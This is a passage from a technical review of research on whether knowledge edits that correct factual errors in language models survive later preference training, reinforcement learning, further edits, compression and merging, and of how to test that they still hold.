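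Even the right reference model protects a fact only if the preference data cover it, because the loss is a sum over preference pairs. If no pair concerns Australia's capital, the loss doesn't include the reference model's odds on Canberra. The fix then survives only if training on the other pairs makes small changes to the weights, or happens not to affect what the model uses to recall the capital.

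Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, has the same limit. It trains a reward model to predict raters' choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing from the reference model. That penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts.

Training can also make the right answer less likely when it is the preferred response in a pair, because m depends only on a ratio. Suppose Canberra is preferred to Sydney, and training cuts the probability of Canberra from 80% to 40% and of Sydney from 10% to 0.5%. The loss falls to 0.58, but the model now gives the right answer half as often. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, such as another city or a refusal.

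### When the old error wins the comparison

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, also use Australia's capital as their example. A rater who judges on style without checking the fact might prefer a confident statement that the capital is Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city, to the bare answer "Canberra". DPO then raises the probability of the whole preferred response, including the word "Sydney", because the loss does not distinguish the words that pleased the rater from the words that were false. Chaduvula and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that raters often prefer confident errors, but did not test it themselves.

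A model with a working fix rarely makes the old error, so few preference pairs built from its own responses would contain it. Ready-made preference datasets are riskier because their responses often come from other models, which may share the misconception that the fix removed.

Chaduvula and colleagues started from a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, had GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual or not, and added invented false versions of correct answers. From these they built 45,000 training pairs. They then trained seven instruction-tuned models with standard DPO and with their own variant, F-DPO, which makes two changes. It swaps the labels wherever the preferred response is false and the rejected one true, and it changes the loss to

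L = −log σ(β(m − λΔ))

where Δ is 1 if the preferred response is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. They set λ to 100. With β at 0.1, for example, the push towards the true response would stay near its maximum until m approached 100, whereas in standard DPO it weakens from the start.

GPT-4o-mini also gave the trained models' answers to separate prompts a score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5, which the team calls the hallucination rate. They tested label swapping on its own in five models.

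| Model | Before (%) | Standard DPO (%) | DPO with swapped labels (%) | F-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | not tested | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | not tested | 11.6 |

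Standard DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in the two that had started with the highest rates. The column with swapped labels is the most informative for a fix because it differs from standard DPO only in which response counts as preferred. With the labels swapped, the rate was lower in all five models, so pairs that reward a false answer do measurable harm. It is less clear how much harm they do in ordinary preference data, because the team adjusted the mix of true and false responses before swapping, which may have made such pairs more common than usual.

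The rates also include more than factual errors. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to a response that went along with a request to bypass encryption, on the grounds that the response promoted illegal acts. The same judge labeled F-DPO's training data and scored its results, which may favor F-DPO, although the judge's scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8).

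On TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on that judge, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. In this one model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score much more than standard DPO did, to 37.1%.

None of these models had been given a fix for hallucination. A higher error rate also does not show which answers changed, or whether a model is more likely to lose a newly corrected fact than one it has always answered correctly.

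### Preference data built from checked facts

Preference training can also be designed to favour true answers. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 181,000 short factual questions in Chinese from an online encyclopedia. A model answered each training question several times with increased randomness, and a second model compared the answers with a reference answer. The team then used DPO to train the first model to prefer its right answers to its wrong ones.

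The method depends on a model sometimes producing the right answer to a question it usually gets wrong. Baichuan1 answered 48% of the test questions correctly on a single careful try, and substantially more when it had eight varied tries and only one had to be right. The paper reports that training Qwen and Baichuan models this way raised their scores on all seven benchmarks tested, including ones for helpfulness and general skills, and that earlier methods that trained on open-ended questions lowered scores on some of them.

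Training of this kind would probably support a weak fix. A question produces a pair only if the model gives at least one right and one wrong answer, so a fix that works half the time would yield many pairs that favour it. A fix that works every time would yield none, and the training would not directly reinforce it. The answer key is again a risk, because if it held the old error, the training would favour that error instead. Zhang and colleagues rated about 86% of a sample of 1,000 questions as high quality, and the rest included questions with wrong or outdated answers.

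Researchers have also used preference objectives to make the edits themselves. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), plain DPO did about as well after 100 successive edits as a version adapted for editing, but much worse after 500. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method kept more of its early edits than AlphaEdit did over 1,000 edits. In both cases the later training was more editing, so neither result shows how well such edits would survive preference training for tone or helpfulness.

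### Reinforcement learning that rewards the edited answer

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to edited models. It addressed a weakness in the usual tests of edits, many of which give the model the correct beginning of the answer and check the next word. In use, a model has to continue from its own words, and it may reason its way back to the old fact. Li and colleagues therefore let each model reason step by step and finish its answer, then had GPT-4.1 grade it. On this test, AlphaEdit scored only 18.7% on one dataset after 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

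Their method has two stages. The first makes the edit by fine-tuning one MLP matrix in each of five fairly early layers. To create the training text, the researchers have the unedited model write out its reasoning for a question, then replace its final answer with the new one. Training stops pushing up the probability of any word once it reaches 1.6 times its value before the edit, which keeps each edit small.

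The second stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each edited question, and a program scores them. The final answer counts for 70% of the score, and the rest depends on format, on leaving out irrelevant text, and on whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group:

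Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R₈) / 8

where Rᵢ is the score of response i. Training makes responses with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for departing from a reference model. Li and colleagues used the edited model as the reference.

If only one of the eight responses gives the edited answer, and all eight score equally on everything else, that response gets an Aᵢ of about 0.61 and the others get about −0.09. If none gives it, the answer term contributes nothing. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify an edit that the model already expresses occasionally, but has difficulty when the edit never appears in the responses. The results fit this account. In the table, FT-M is an editor based on fine-tuning, and MMKE is based on merging models. ZsRE and QAEdit are sets of factual questions, and CounterFact is a set of false facts for testing edits.

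| Model and dataset | Edit | Correct before GRPO (%) | Correct after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | none | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | FT-M | 16.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | first stage of EtCon | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAEdit | FT-M | 14.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAEdit | MMKE | 12.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAEdit | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

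The unedited Llama model gained only 2.4 percentage points, so the rewards alone did not teach it the new facts. EtCon's own edit had little effect on the model's answers before GRPO, but two thirds of the answers were right afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the edit was present but mostly unused, although the paper does not report an unedited control on that dataset. AlphaEdit had broken the Qwen model altogether, and GRPO did not repair it at all. GRPO also did not undo side effects in the Llama model edited with AlphaEdit, whose accuracy on unrelated questions had dropped from 38.6% to 6.3% after the edit and was 5.4% after GRPO.

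Old facts also persisted under the edits. One edit changed the citizenship of Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football manager, to the United States. When the researchers removed the score for consistency, a model reasoned that he was Portuguese, answered with the United States, which earned the reward, and then corrected itself in the same line. Without the score for leaving out irrelevant text, it named both countries. A true fix might hold up better than this invented one, because it would agree with more of what the model has learned. But the model could still retain the old error alongside the right answer, and the reward would help determine which one the user sees.

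Li and colleagues' experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently destroy edits. It doesn't show whether edits survive unrelated reinforcement learning, because the model was rewarded for giving the edited answer. The method also used the edited model as its reference, and without a run using a different reference, we can't tell how much that choice helped.

### Reinforcement learning for another purpose

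When developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the reward is usually unrelated to the repaired fact. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how such training affects a different kind of error. They gave models tasks that required a software tool, such as looking up the current time, but provided no suitable one. A model failed if it invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

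When no tools were available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 34.8% of 296 requests. The failure rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning on tool use that required the model to reason first, and to 41.4% after training with the same data and rewards but no reasoning step. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning matters more than the reinforcement learning. But the version that reasoned also learned its task much better (its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the other version), so it may have failed more because training changed it more. Training on mathematics alone, without tools, also raised the failure rate.

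Inventing a tool is a different error from misremembering a fact, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning often helps models recall facts. The more relevant result comes from Yin and colleagues' comparison of the models' internal vectors before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests.

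ROME and MEMIT usually write edits in those layers, and they depend on recognising a key. If later training changes the subject's key from k to k′, a ROME edit contributes

ΔWk′ = s(v − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k

If the key is unchanged, s is 1. If s falls to 0.7, the layer adds only 70% of the intended correction, even though the edited matrix is unchanged. We can't calculate s from the similarity score, because the score compares patterns across many prompts and ignores any rotation they share. Yin and colleagues also didn't test factual questions. Their result shows that training on one subject can leave the vectors for that subject nearly intact while shifting those for something outside the training. Most repaired facts would be outside the training.

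Yin and colleagues then used DPO to reduce the tool errors, training the model to admit when it lacked a tool and to use one when it had it. The failure rate without tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also dropped, from 0.45 to 0.34. Similar training towards caution could make a model decline to answer a question whose answer a fix had corrected, so any test has to check whether the model is refusing to answer or has forgotten the correction.

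### Whether post-training moves stored facts

Du and colleagues found little sign that post-training moves facts to other layers, which could leave an edit in a place the model no longer uses for that fact. They mapped where models hold facts by swapping internal vectors between true and false statements and recording where a swap changed whether the model judged a statement true. The correlation with the base model's map was about as high for a model that had only gone through SFT as for one that had gone through every post-training stage. However, those two models came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

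The maps were also coarse, because the team set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest before comparing them. High correlations therefore show that the strongest locations stayed the same, but would not reveal small shifts. Even so, in two of the seven datasets, individual locations differed by as much as half the scale.

The same study found a larger change in how models refuse. Post-training changed the direction in a model's internal vectors that controls refusal, but largely preserved the single direction that separates true statements from false ones. So a model could retain a fact and still distinguish true from false, yet answer less often.

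Du and colleagues also describe work by Lee and colleagues (2024) on using DPO to reduce toxic language. DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned many small changes that bypassed them. If DPO works the same way on facts, preference training that favours an old error would bypass a fix but leave most of it in the weights. A fix made with DPO would likewise leave the old error in place, and the error could return if later training disturbed the bypass.

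All of this evidence concerns facts learned in ordinary training, and edited facts may be less durable. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* found that during later SFT, models retained the facts they already knew but did not reliably retain edited facts.

### What to expect, and how to test it

A direct test could start from a model such as Olmo 3, whose developer has published the checkpoint from just before preference training. A team would correct about 1,000 verified errors in that checkpoint, keep an uncorrected copy, and give both the same later training. The predictions below follow from the mathematics and the indirect evidence. The first is the least certain because it rests mainly on Du and colleagues' maps and on one model in which DPO did less damage than SFT.

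| Later training | Expected effect on the fix | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs unrelated to the repaired facts | Most fixes hold, and those with the narrowest lead over the old error fail first | Losses as large as after SFT on the same preferred responses |
| The same, plus pairs in which the old error wins | Old errors return, faster when β is low | No more losses than without those pairs |
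| The same pairs again, with the unfixed checkpoint as reference | More old errors return | No difference between the two references |
| GRPO on mathematics, with and without written reasoning | Edits in early layers weaken where the subjects' keys have shifted | Edits fail although the keys have barely moved |
| GRPO that rewards the repaired answers | Weak fixes become more reliable | Gains no larger than in the unfixed copy |

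SFT on the preferred responses is an important comparison because it uses the same text, so if it destroyed more fixes than DPO, the difference would come from the training objective rather than the text. With 1,000 working fixes and a retention rate near 90%, each result would vary by about two percentage points either way by chance, so the test could detect a difference of four or five points between runs, but not one point. Training with adapters would help explain any losses, because the team could remove the adapter and restore it one layer at a time to find which layers bring back the old answer.

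## What later edits, model merging and compression do to the fix

After making a fix, a developer may correct a second batch of errors, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, merge it with another model or replace it with a new version. Researchers have measured how well edits survive later edits and compression. Only one relevant study looks at merging, and apparently none looks at moving a factual fix to a new version.

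### When a second edit disturbs the first

Suppose ROME has changed a matrix to W₁, which returns the value v₁ for the key k₁. A second edit to the same matrix stores v₂ for the key k₂. For the first key, the matrix now returns

v₁ + s(v₂ − W₁k₂), where s = k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁ / k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂

If the keys have little in common, s is close to 0 and the first edit survives. But two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, so s is close to 1, W₁k₂ is close to v₁, and the matrix returns roughly v₂ for the first key. If a developer corrects Australia's capital and later its currency, the first fix therefore survives only if v₂ also encodes the right capital.

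Small overlaps also add up over many edits, and the weights drift away from the values the rest of the model relies on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most methods could make only a few dozen edits before a model's general abilities suffered. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), four methods including MEMIT and AlphaEdit reduced Llama-3's scores on language-understanding tasks to almost zero within about 4,000 edits. The paper's own method avoided this collapse over 20,877 edits.

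Several other recent editors also last for tens of thousands of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, attribute this to a step these editors share, called lifelong normalisation. UltraEdit, for example, records two vectors for each new fact at the layer it will change. One is the key, and the other is the gradient, which indicates how the layer's output should change. UltraEdit joins them into one vector z and rescales each of its numbers:

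z̃ = (z − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over all the facts edited so far. It then uses least squares to find the weight change, with a penalty on large changes. Ma and colleagues prove that successive changes become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size, so each new edit hardly affects the old ones. The proof assumes that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients shift less and less as editing goes on. A developer who corrects geography one month and medicine the next may not meet the first condition.

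In *UltraEdit*, which introduced the method, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that average efficacy across three models after 20,000 edits was 84.5% with normalisation and 36.2% without it. When they stopped updating the normalisation statistics μ and σ during editing, efficacy was 1.1%. Anyone planning further batches of edits therefore has good reason to save these statistics with the model.

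The table gives efficacy after about 20,000 edits in the main comparison. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and FEVER is a set of claims to verify. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory, and RLEdit uses a hypernetwork with the same normalisation as UltraEdit.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE (%) | Llama-3-8B, FEVER (%) | Mistral-7B, ZsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.2 | 16.2 | 13.7 |
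| AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 40.9 | 86.4 | 34.0 |
| RLEdit | 91.3 | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 85.3 |

AlphaEdit's results vary widely between papers. On ZsRE with Llama-3, it scores 2% after 15,000 edits in *MEMOIR* (2025) but 74.3% after 20,000 in the paper by Gu and colleagues. They edited 100 facts at a time, so a difference in batch size might explain the gap. The two papers report similar results for WISE.

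Gu and colleagues also used UltraEdit to make two million edits to Llama-3 from a larger dataset, and efficacy was still 83.5%. If that score covers all the edits, at least 67% of the first million must have survived the second million. They did not test the model's general abilities beyond 20,000 edits. Yang and colleagues claim high success with 100,000 facts, but their method goes through all the facts repeatedly, so their result shows how many facts a model can hold, not whether one batch survives the next.

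Storing edits outside the weights avoids most interference, but it doesn't guarantee that a fix will carry over to paraphrases. In the *MEMOIR* tests, GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited prompts after 15,000 edits, but only 0.28 on paraphrases. The paper's own method, also called MEMOIR, scored 0.87 on the edited prompts and 0.78 on paraphrases.

### Forgotten edits and failed edits

These averages don't measure retention, because an edit that never worked lowers them as much as one that worked and later failed. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two cases by comparing the first and last quarters of a sequence of edits in the final model. With two fine-tuning editors and one based on DPO, recent edits scored considerably higher than early ones, which indicates forgetting. With WISE, both quarters scored about equally low. The test used a vision-language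 model, Qwen3-VL (4B), so the result may not carry over to text-only models. *HiEdit* (2026) shows the same pattern in a text model edited up to 20,000 times, with older methods failing mostly on early edits, but it gives only a handful of examples.

An editing method can also protect earlier edits by limiting how much each new edit interferes with them. *BetaEdit* (2026) added a constraint that does this, and every editing method tested with it remained effective over 10,000 edits to GPT-J and Llama-3.

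Sometimes a developer wants to undo an edit, for instance because the new answer was wrong. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and then edited them back. The models usually stayed stable, although the editing method ROME occasionally broke one. The team tested only one edit and one reversal at a time.

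### Rounding and pruning the weights

In quantisation, the form of compression that stores weights with fewer bits, a b-bit weight can take only 2ᵇ values. If these are evenly spaced over a range R, the gap between neighbouring values is

q = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

The gap between permitted values, q, is R/255 at 8 bits and R/15 at 4 bits, where R is the range of the weights, so it is 17 times as wide at 4 bits. According to *CACHE-UK* (2026), a paper on editing compressed models for finance, an edit disappears if it changes every weight by less than q. That claim is too strong for a model stored at full precision, because its weights can lie anywhere between the permitted values.

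Suppose the gap between permitted values is 0.010 and an edit adds 0.002 to many weights. A weight of 0.031 becomes 0.033, and both round to 0.030, so the edit has no effect on that weight. But a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.036, which changes its rounded value from 0.030 to 0.040. About one weight in five crosses a rounding boundary like this, and each of those moves by five times the intended amount. The average change is about right but noisy, and a wider gap adds more noise. If the model was already quantised before the edit, every weight starts exactly on a permitted value. Adding 0.002 moves none of them across a rounding boundary, so rounding on the same grid removes the edit completely.

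Pruning sets weights to zero, which removes both the original value and any change the edit made. Wanda, a common method, removes weights that are small and receive weak inputs. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove by solving a regression problem.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combined three ways of editing Llama-3-8B with these two methods and with two quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column, while AWQ protects the few weights that matter most to the model's accuracy. They made 50 ZsRE edits at a time, repeated this with ten batches, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the answers matched the intended ones.

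The first number in each table cell is for editing the model and then compressing it, which tests whether an existing fix survives. The second is for compressing first, which generally meant the team had to decompress the model to edit it, then compress it again.

| Compression | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
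| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.21 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.01 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 1.00 |
| SparseGPT, 25% removed | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| SparseGPT, 45% removed | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| Wanda, 45% removed | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.37 / 0.74 |

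Edits survived 8-bit quantization intact. At 4 bits, the quantization method mattered a great deal. A LoRA edit kept 91% of its score under AWQ but only 58% under GPTQ. MEMIT edits usually survived heavier compression better than the other two kinds of edit.

The better order also depended on the compression method. With GPTQ at 3 or 4 bits, editing first worked better for all three editors, which fits the rounding argument. With AWQ at 3 bits, compressing first was clearly better, which the argument does not explain. With heavy pruning, compressing first also worked better for fine-tuning and LoRA edits, but made little difference to MEMIT.

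A general benchmark can miss this damage. When the team applied 4-bit GPTQ to the fine-tuned edits, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, dropped only from 61% to 59%, while the edit score dropped from 0.99 to 0.79. Compression can also hurt accuracy more on paraphrases than on the edited wording. In *CACHE-UK*, models edited with existing methods scored almost perfectly on the edited prompts at 4 bits but got only 12–22% of the paraphrases right.

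Small differences in the table mean little. MEMIT's score rose from 0.89 to 0.94 after 8-bit compression, and there is no obvious reason why rounding would improve an edit. In a stranger result not shown in the table, MEMIT edits scored 0.70 after Wanda removed 25% of the weights, but 0.85 after it removed 35%. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the score at 25% was 0.94. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that this version is less sensitive to the order of the two steps, but the base model's low score may be an outlier.

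Two more recent studies of compression tested facts learned in ordinary training, not edited facts. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation usually weakened factual recall, more so in smaller models, but occasionally improved it. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested rounding the vectors passing through the model instead of its weights. At 4 bits, each model failed 139 to 164 questions it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered only 44 to 58 it had previously failed. A model was more likely to lose a fact if fewer of the other models knew it.

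### Merging with another model

The simplest merge averages the weights of two models. If one contains an edit E and the other has been fine-tuned for another purpose, which changed its weights by D, the average is

W + (E + D) / 2

Averaging an edited model's weights equally with those of a model that lacks the edit keeps only half the edit, along with half of the other model's changes. If both models descend from the same fixed checkpoint and neither has altered the edit since, the average keeps it in full. Another kind of merge adds both models' changes to the original weights instead of averaging. The edit then keeps its full strength, but the other model's changes can still interfere with it.

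Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, tested the easiest case, where D is zero. They fine-tuned the MLP in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts, then merged the result with the unedited original to restore general abilities that the edits had damaged. The merged weights were

W + (1 − α) · top(E)

where α sets the share of the original model, and top(E) keeps only the largest changes in each matrix.

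| Dataset | Edit success before merging (%) | After merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| WikiData, recent facts | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| WikiBio | 99.5 | 96.5 |
| WikiData, false facts | 99.1 | 84.0 |

Most edits survived, even though the merge had weakened them. The largest loss was on false facts, which contradict what the model learned in pretraining. On ZsRE, success on paraphrases dropped only from 93.3% to 91.6%, but success on questions that required reasoning with the new fact dropped from 47.5% to 39.6%. The paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent, so these figures need some caution. For example, the edited model's accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, is 79.0% in one place and 41.6% in another.

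There seems to be no published test of whether edits survive a merge with a different fine-tuned model.

### Moving a fix to a new version

When a developer releases an instruction-tuned version or a successor, the surest way to transfer a fix is to repeat the original procedure on the new model. This requires having the list of corrected facts and testing which ones the new model still gets wrong. The two models can have different numbers and sizes of layers.

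Kolbeinsson and colleagues used MEMIT to edit the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B separately. They then applied RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge. The edits worked about equally well in both models, scoring 0.96 in the base model and 0.94 in the instruction-tuned one.

Copying the weight difference is cheaper. The developer adds what the fix changed to the new model:

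W(new, fixed) = W(new) + [W(old, fixed) − W(old)]

This works only if the matrices have the same dimensions. One advantage over fixing a base model before post-training is that post-training can't weaken a fix added afterwards. But the edit still depends on the old model's keys, so if the new model's keys differ, the edit may have less effect or change the wrong facts.

Weight differences can carry skills between model versions. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the differences that SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning had made to Llama 3.1 and added them to Llama 3.0. It reports that this transferred advanced abilities, in tests that included mathematics and following instructions. *GIFT* (2026) describes similar work, including Shadow-FT, which trains a base model and adds the change to its instruction-tuned version. These experiments transferred broad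 abilities, which involve changes to many weights. No one appears to have published a test that copies a factual edit from a base model to its instruction-tuned version or to its successor.

The third option is to reuse an inference-time vector, like the ones Lu and colleagues added to Llama-3.2-3B. This requires the new model's internal vectors to be the same length as the original model's. Lu and colleagues did not test such reuse.

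## Measuring whether the fix still holds

After training a repaired model further, a developer can retest it on the questions the fix was meant to correct and count the right answers. The count shows how often users will now get right answers to those questions, but not how much the fix still contributes. Measuring the fix's contribution requires testing four checkpoints with the same questions and grading rule.

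### Four checkpoints

| | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fix | 1. Unfixed | 3. Unfixed, then trained |
| With the fix | 2. Fixed | 4. Fixed, then trained |

The two training runs should use the same data, in the same order, with the same settings. In preference training, each run should use its own starting checkpoint as the reference model, so that neither is pulled towards the other's answers. Comparing checkpoints 2 and 4 shows which answers changed, and comparing 3 and 4 shows what effect the fix still has.

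Developers need checkpoint 3, though they may be tempted to skip it because it requires a second training run. They chose the questions because the model failed them, so the unfixed model's score starts at zero and can only rise, even if nobody fixes anything.

A model may later give correct answers to questions it failed when the developer compiled the list. The later training may have contained some of the facts or made the model better at stating what it already knows. The model may also have failed the first time by chance. Suppose it picks its words with some randomness and answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time. If it fails while the developer is compiling the list, the question goes on the list, and the model will still get it right in 40% of later tests. Asking checkpoint 1 the same questions again, before any further training, shows how large this effect is. Always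 taking the model's most likely word removes that randomness, but a small change in the weights can still change whether the model gets a borderline question right.

Test edits that insert false facts need the control too. In one test by Cheng and colleagues, unedited Llama-2 already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 20 of the 100 facts and 35% of the paraphrases. An efficacy of 20% after later training would therefore be no better than no edit. Cheng and colleagues trained all four kinds of model, but their main analysis of survival compares checkpoints 2 and 4. They use checkpoint 3 mostly to confirm that the fine-tuning worked on its own tasks.

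### What to ask

The questions come from the record made at the time of the fix. They fall into four groups: the exact original questions, paraphrases of them, questions that use the corrected fact in longer reasoning, and questions about facts the fix should not have changed.

For the third group, *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes two kinds of benchmark. Some test facts, including chains of several facts, without logical constraints. Others check whether an edited model follows rules linking one fact to another, but writing those rules is laborious and hard to scale. A developer with a few hundred fixes can write one question by hand about a consequence of each. For a fix about Australia's capital, that question might be which city's airport is closest to the Australian parliament. The model must also know the other facts in the chain, so the developer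 should first ask about those separately.

A fix can work on every direct question and still fail on very simple variations. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods performed very poorly on negated prompts like this. When they edited with the negated sentence instead, the models still tended to answer "English" to both forms.

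Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit may tie the subject to a word largely regardless of the words between them. That fits how ROME works, since it changes what the model retrieves at the subject's last token. But a negated sentence has many right completions, and an unedited model might also continue with whatever word it associates most strongly with the name. The score means little until the developer has run the same negated prompts on the unfixed checkpoint and measured how often it gives the old answer.

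The same researchers also asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, and every method scored much lower than it did on direct questions. This test is easier to interpret. For each fix, the developer can ask about one true statement (Canberra is the capital) and one false one (Sydney is the capital), and count a success only if the model judges both correctly. If each answer were scored separately, a model that calls everything true would score 50%.

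Users also argue with models, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tests for this with two challenge prompts from earlier work. The first rejects the new answer and asks the model to think again. The second claims the old fact is right, makes the model appear to have agreed and apologised, and then repeats the question. If later training has left the new answer more likely than the old error, but by a smaller margin, these prompts may reveal the weakness before ordinary questions do.

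### Facts the fix should not have touched

The usual specificity tests compare an edited model's answers with a dataset's answer key, which is a poor guide to how the model answered before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from the ZsRE specificity set. Its answers agreed with the key only about 33% of the time, as graded by an AI judge. An edit can't destroy knowledge the model never had, so about two thirds of the questions couldn't show whether an edit had destroyed any.

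The scoring added further errors. Even among the questions where the judge found agreement, only 0.5% of answers matched the answer key word for word. A more lenient score supplies the correct preceding tokens at each step and gives credit for each token the model predicts correctly. On this score, the model got 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. The scores are close because the model can predict much of an answer from its beginning. For example, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

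A developer can avoid the first problem by testing only questions that the unfixed checkpoint answered correctly. For a finer measure, Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, with no answer key. Their baseline version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability that the model gave to the token w right after the question before the edit, q(w) is the probability it gives now, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 if nothing has changed.

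This measure was designed to compare a model before and after an edit. After later training, D between checkpoints 2 and 4 will be large even if every fact survived, because training on almost anything changes how a model begins its answers. Comparing checkpoints 3 and 4 is more useful because both had the same later training. A large D between them points to a side effect of the fix, though some of the difference will be random variation between the two runs.

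### Letting the model write its own answer

Standard editing tests can also greatly exaggerate how well a fix works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing question sets. They tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing, and made one edit at a time so that edits could not interfere with each other. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with about 96% in standard tests.

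The gap comes mainly from how the methods were tested, since they also scored far lower on two older datasets once the researchers changed the test. A standard test uses the same bare prompt for editing and testing, and supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model answers, a practice called teacher forcing. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives partial credit for matching tokens. The realistic test adds instructions to the prompt, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and uses another model to judge whether the answer is right. The table shows both results for Llama-3-8B on QAEdit.

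| Method | Standard test (%) | Realistic test (%) | Realistic test, paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 10.3 |

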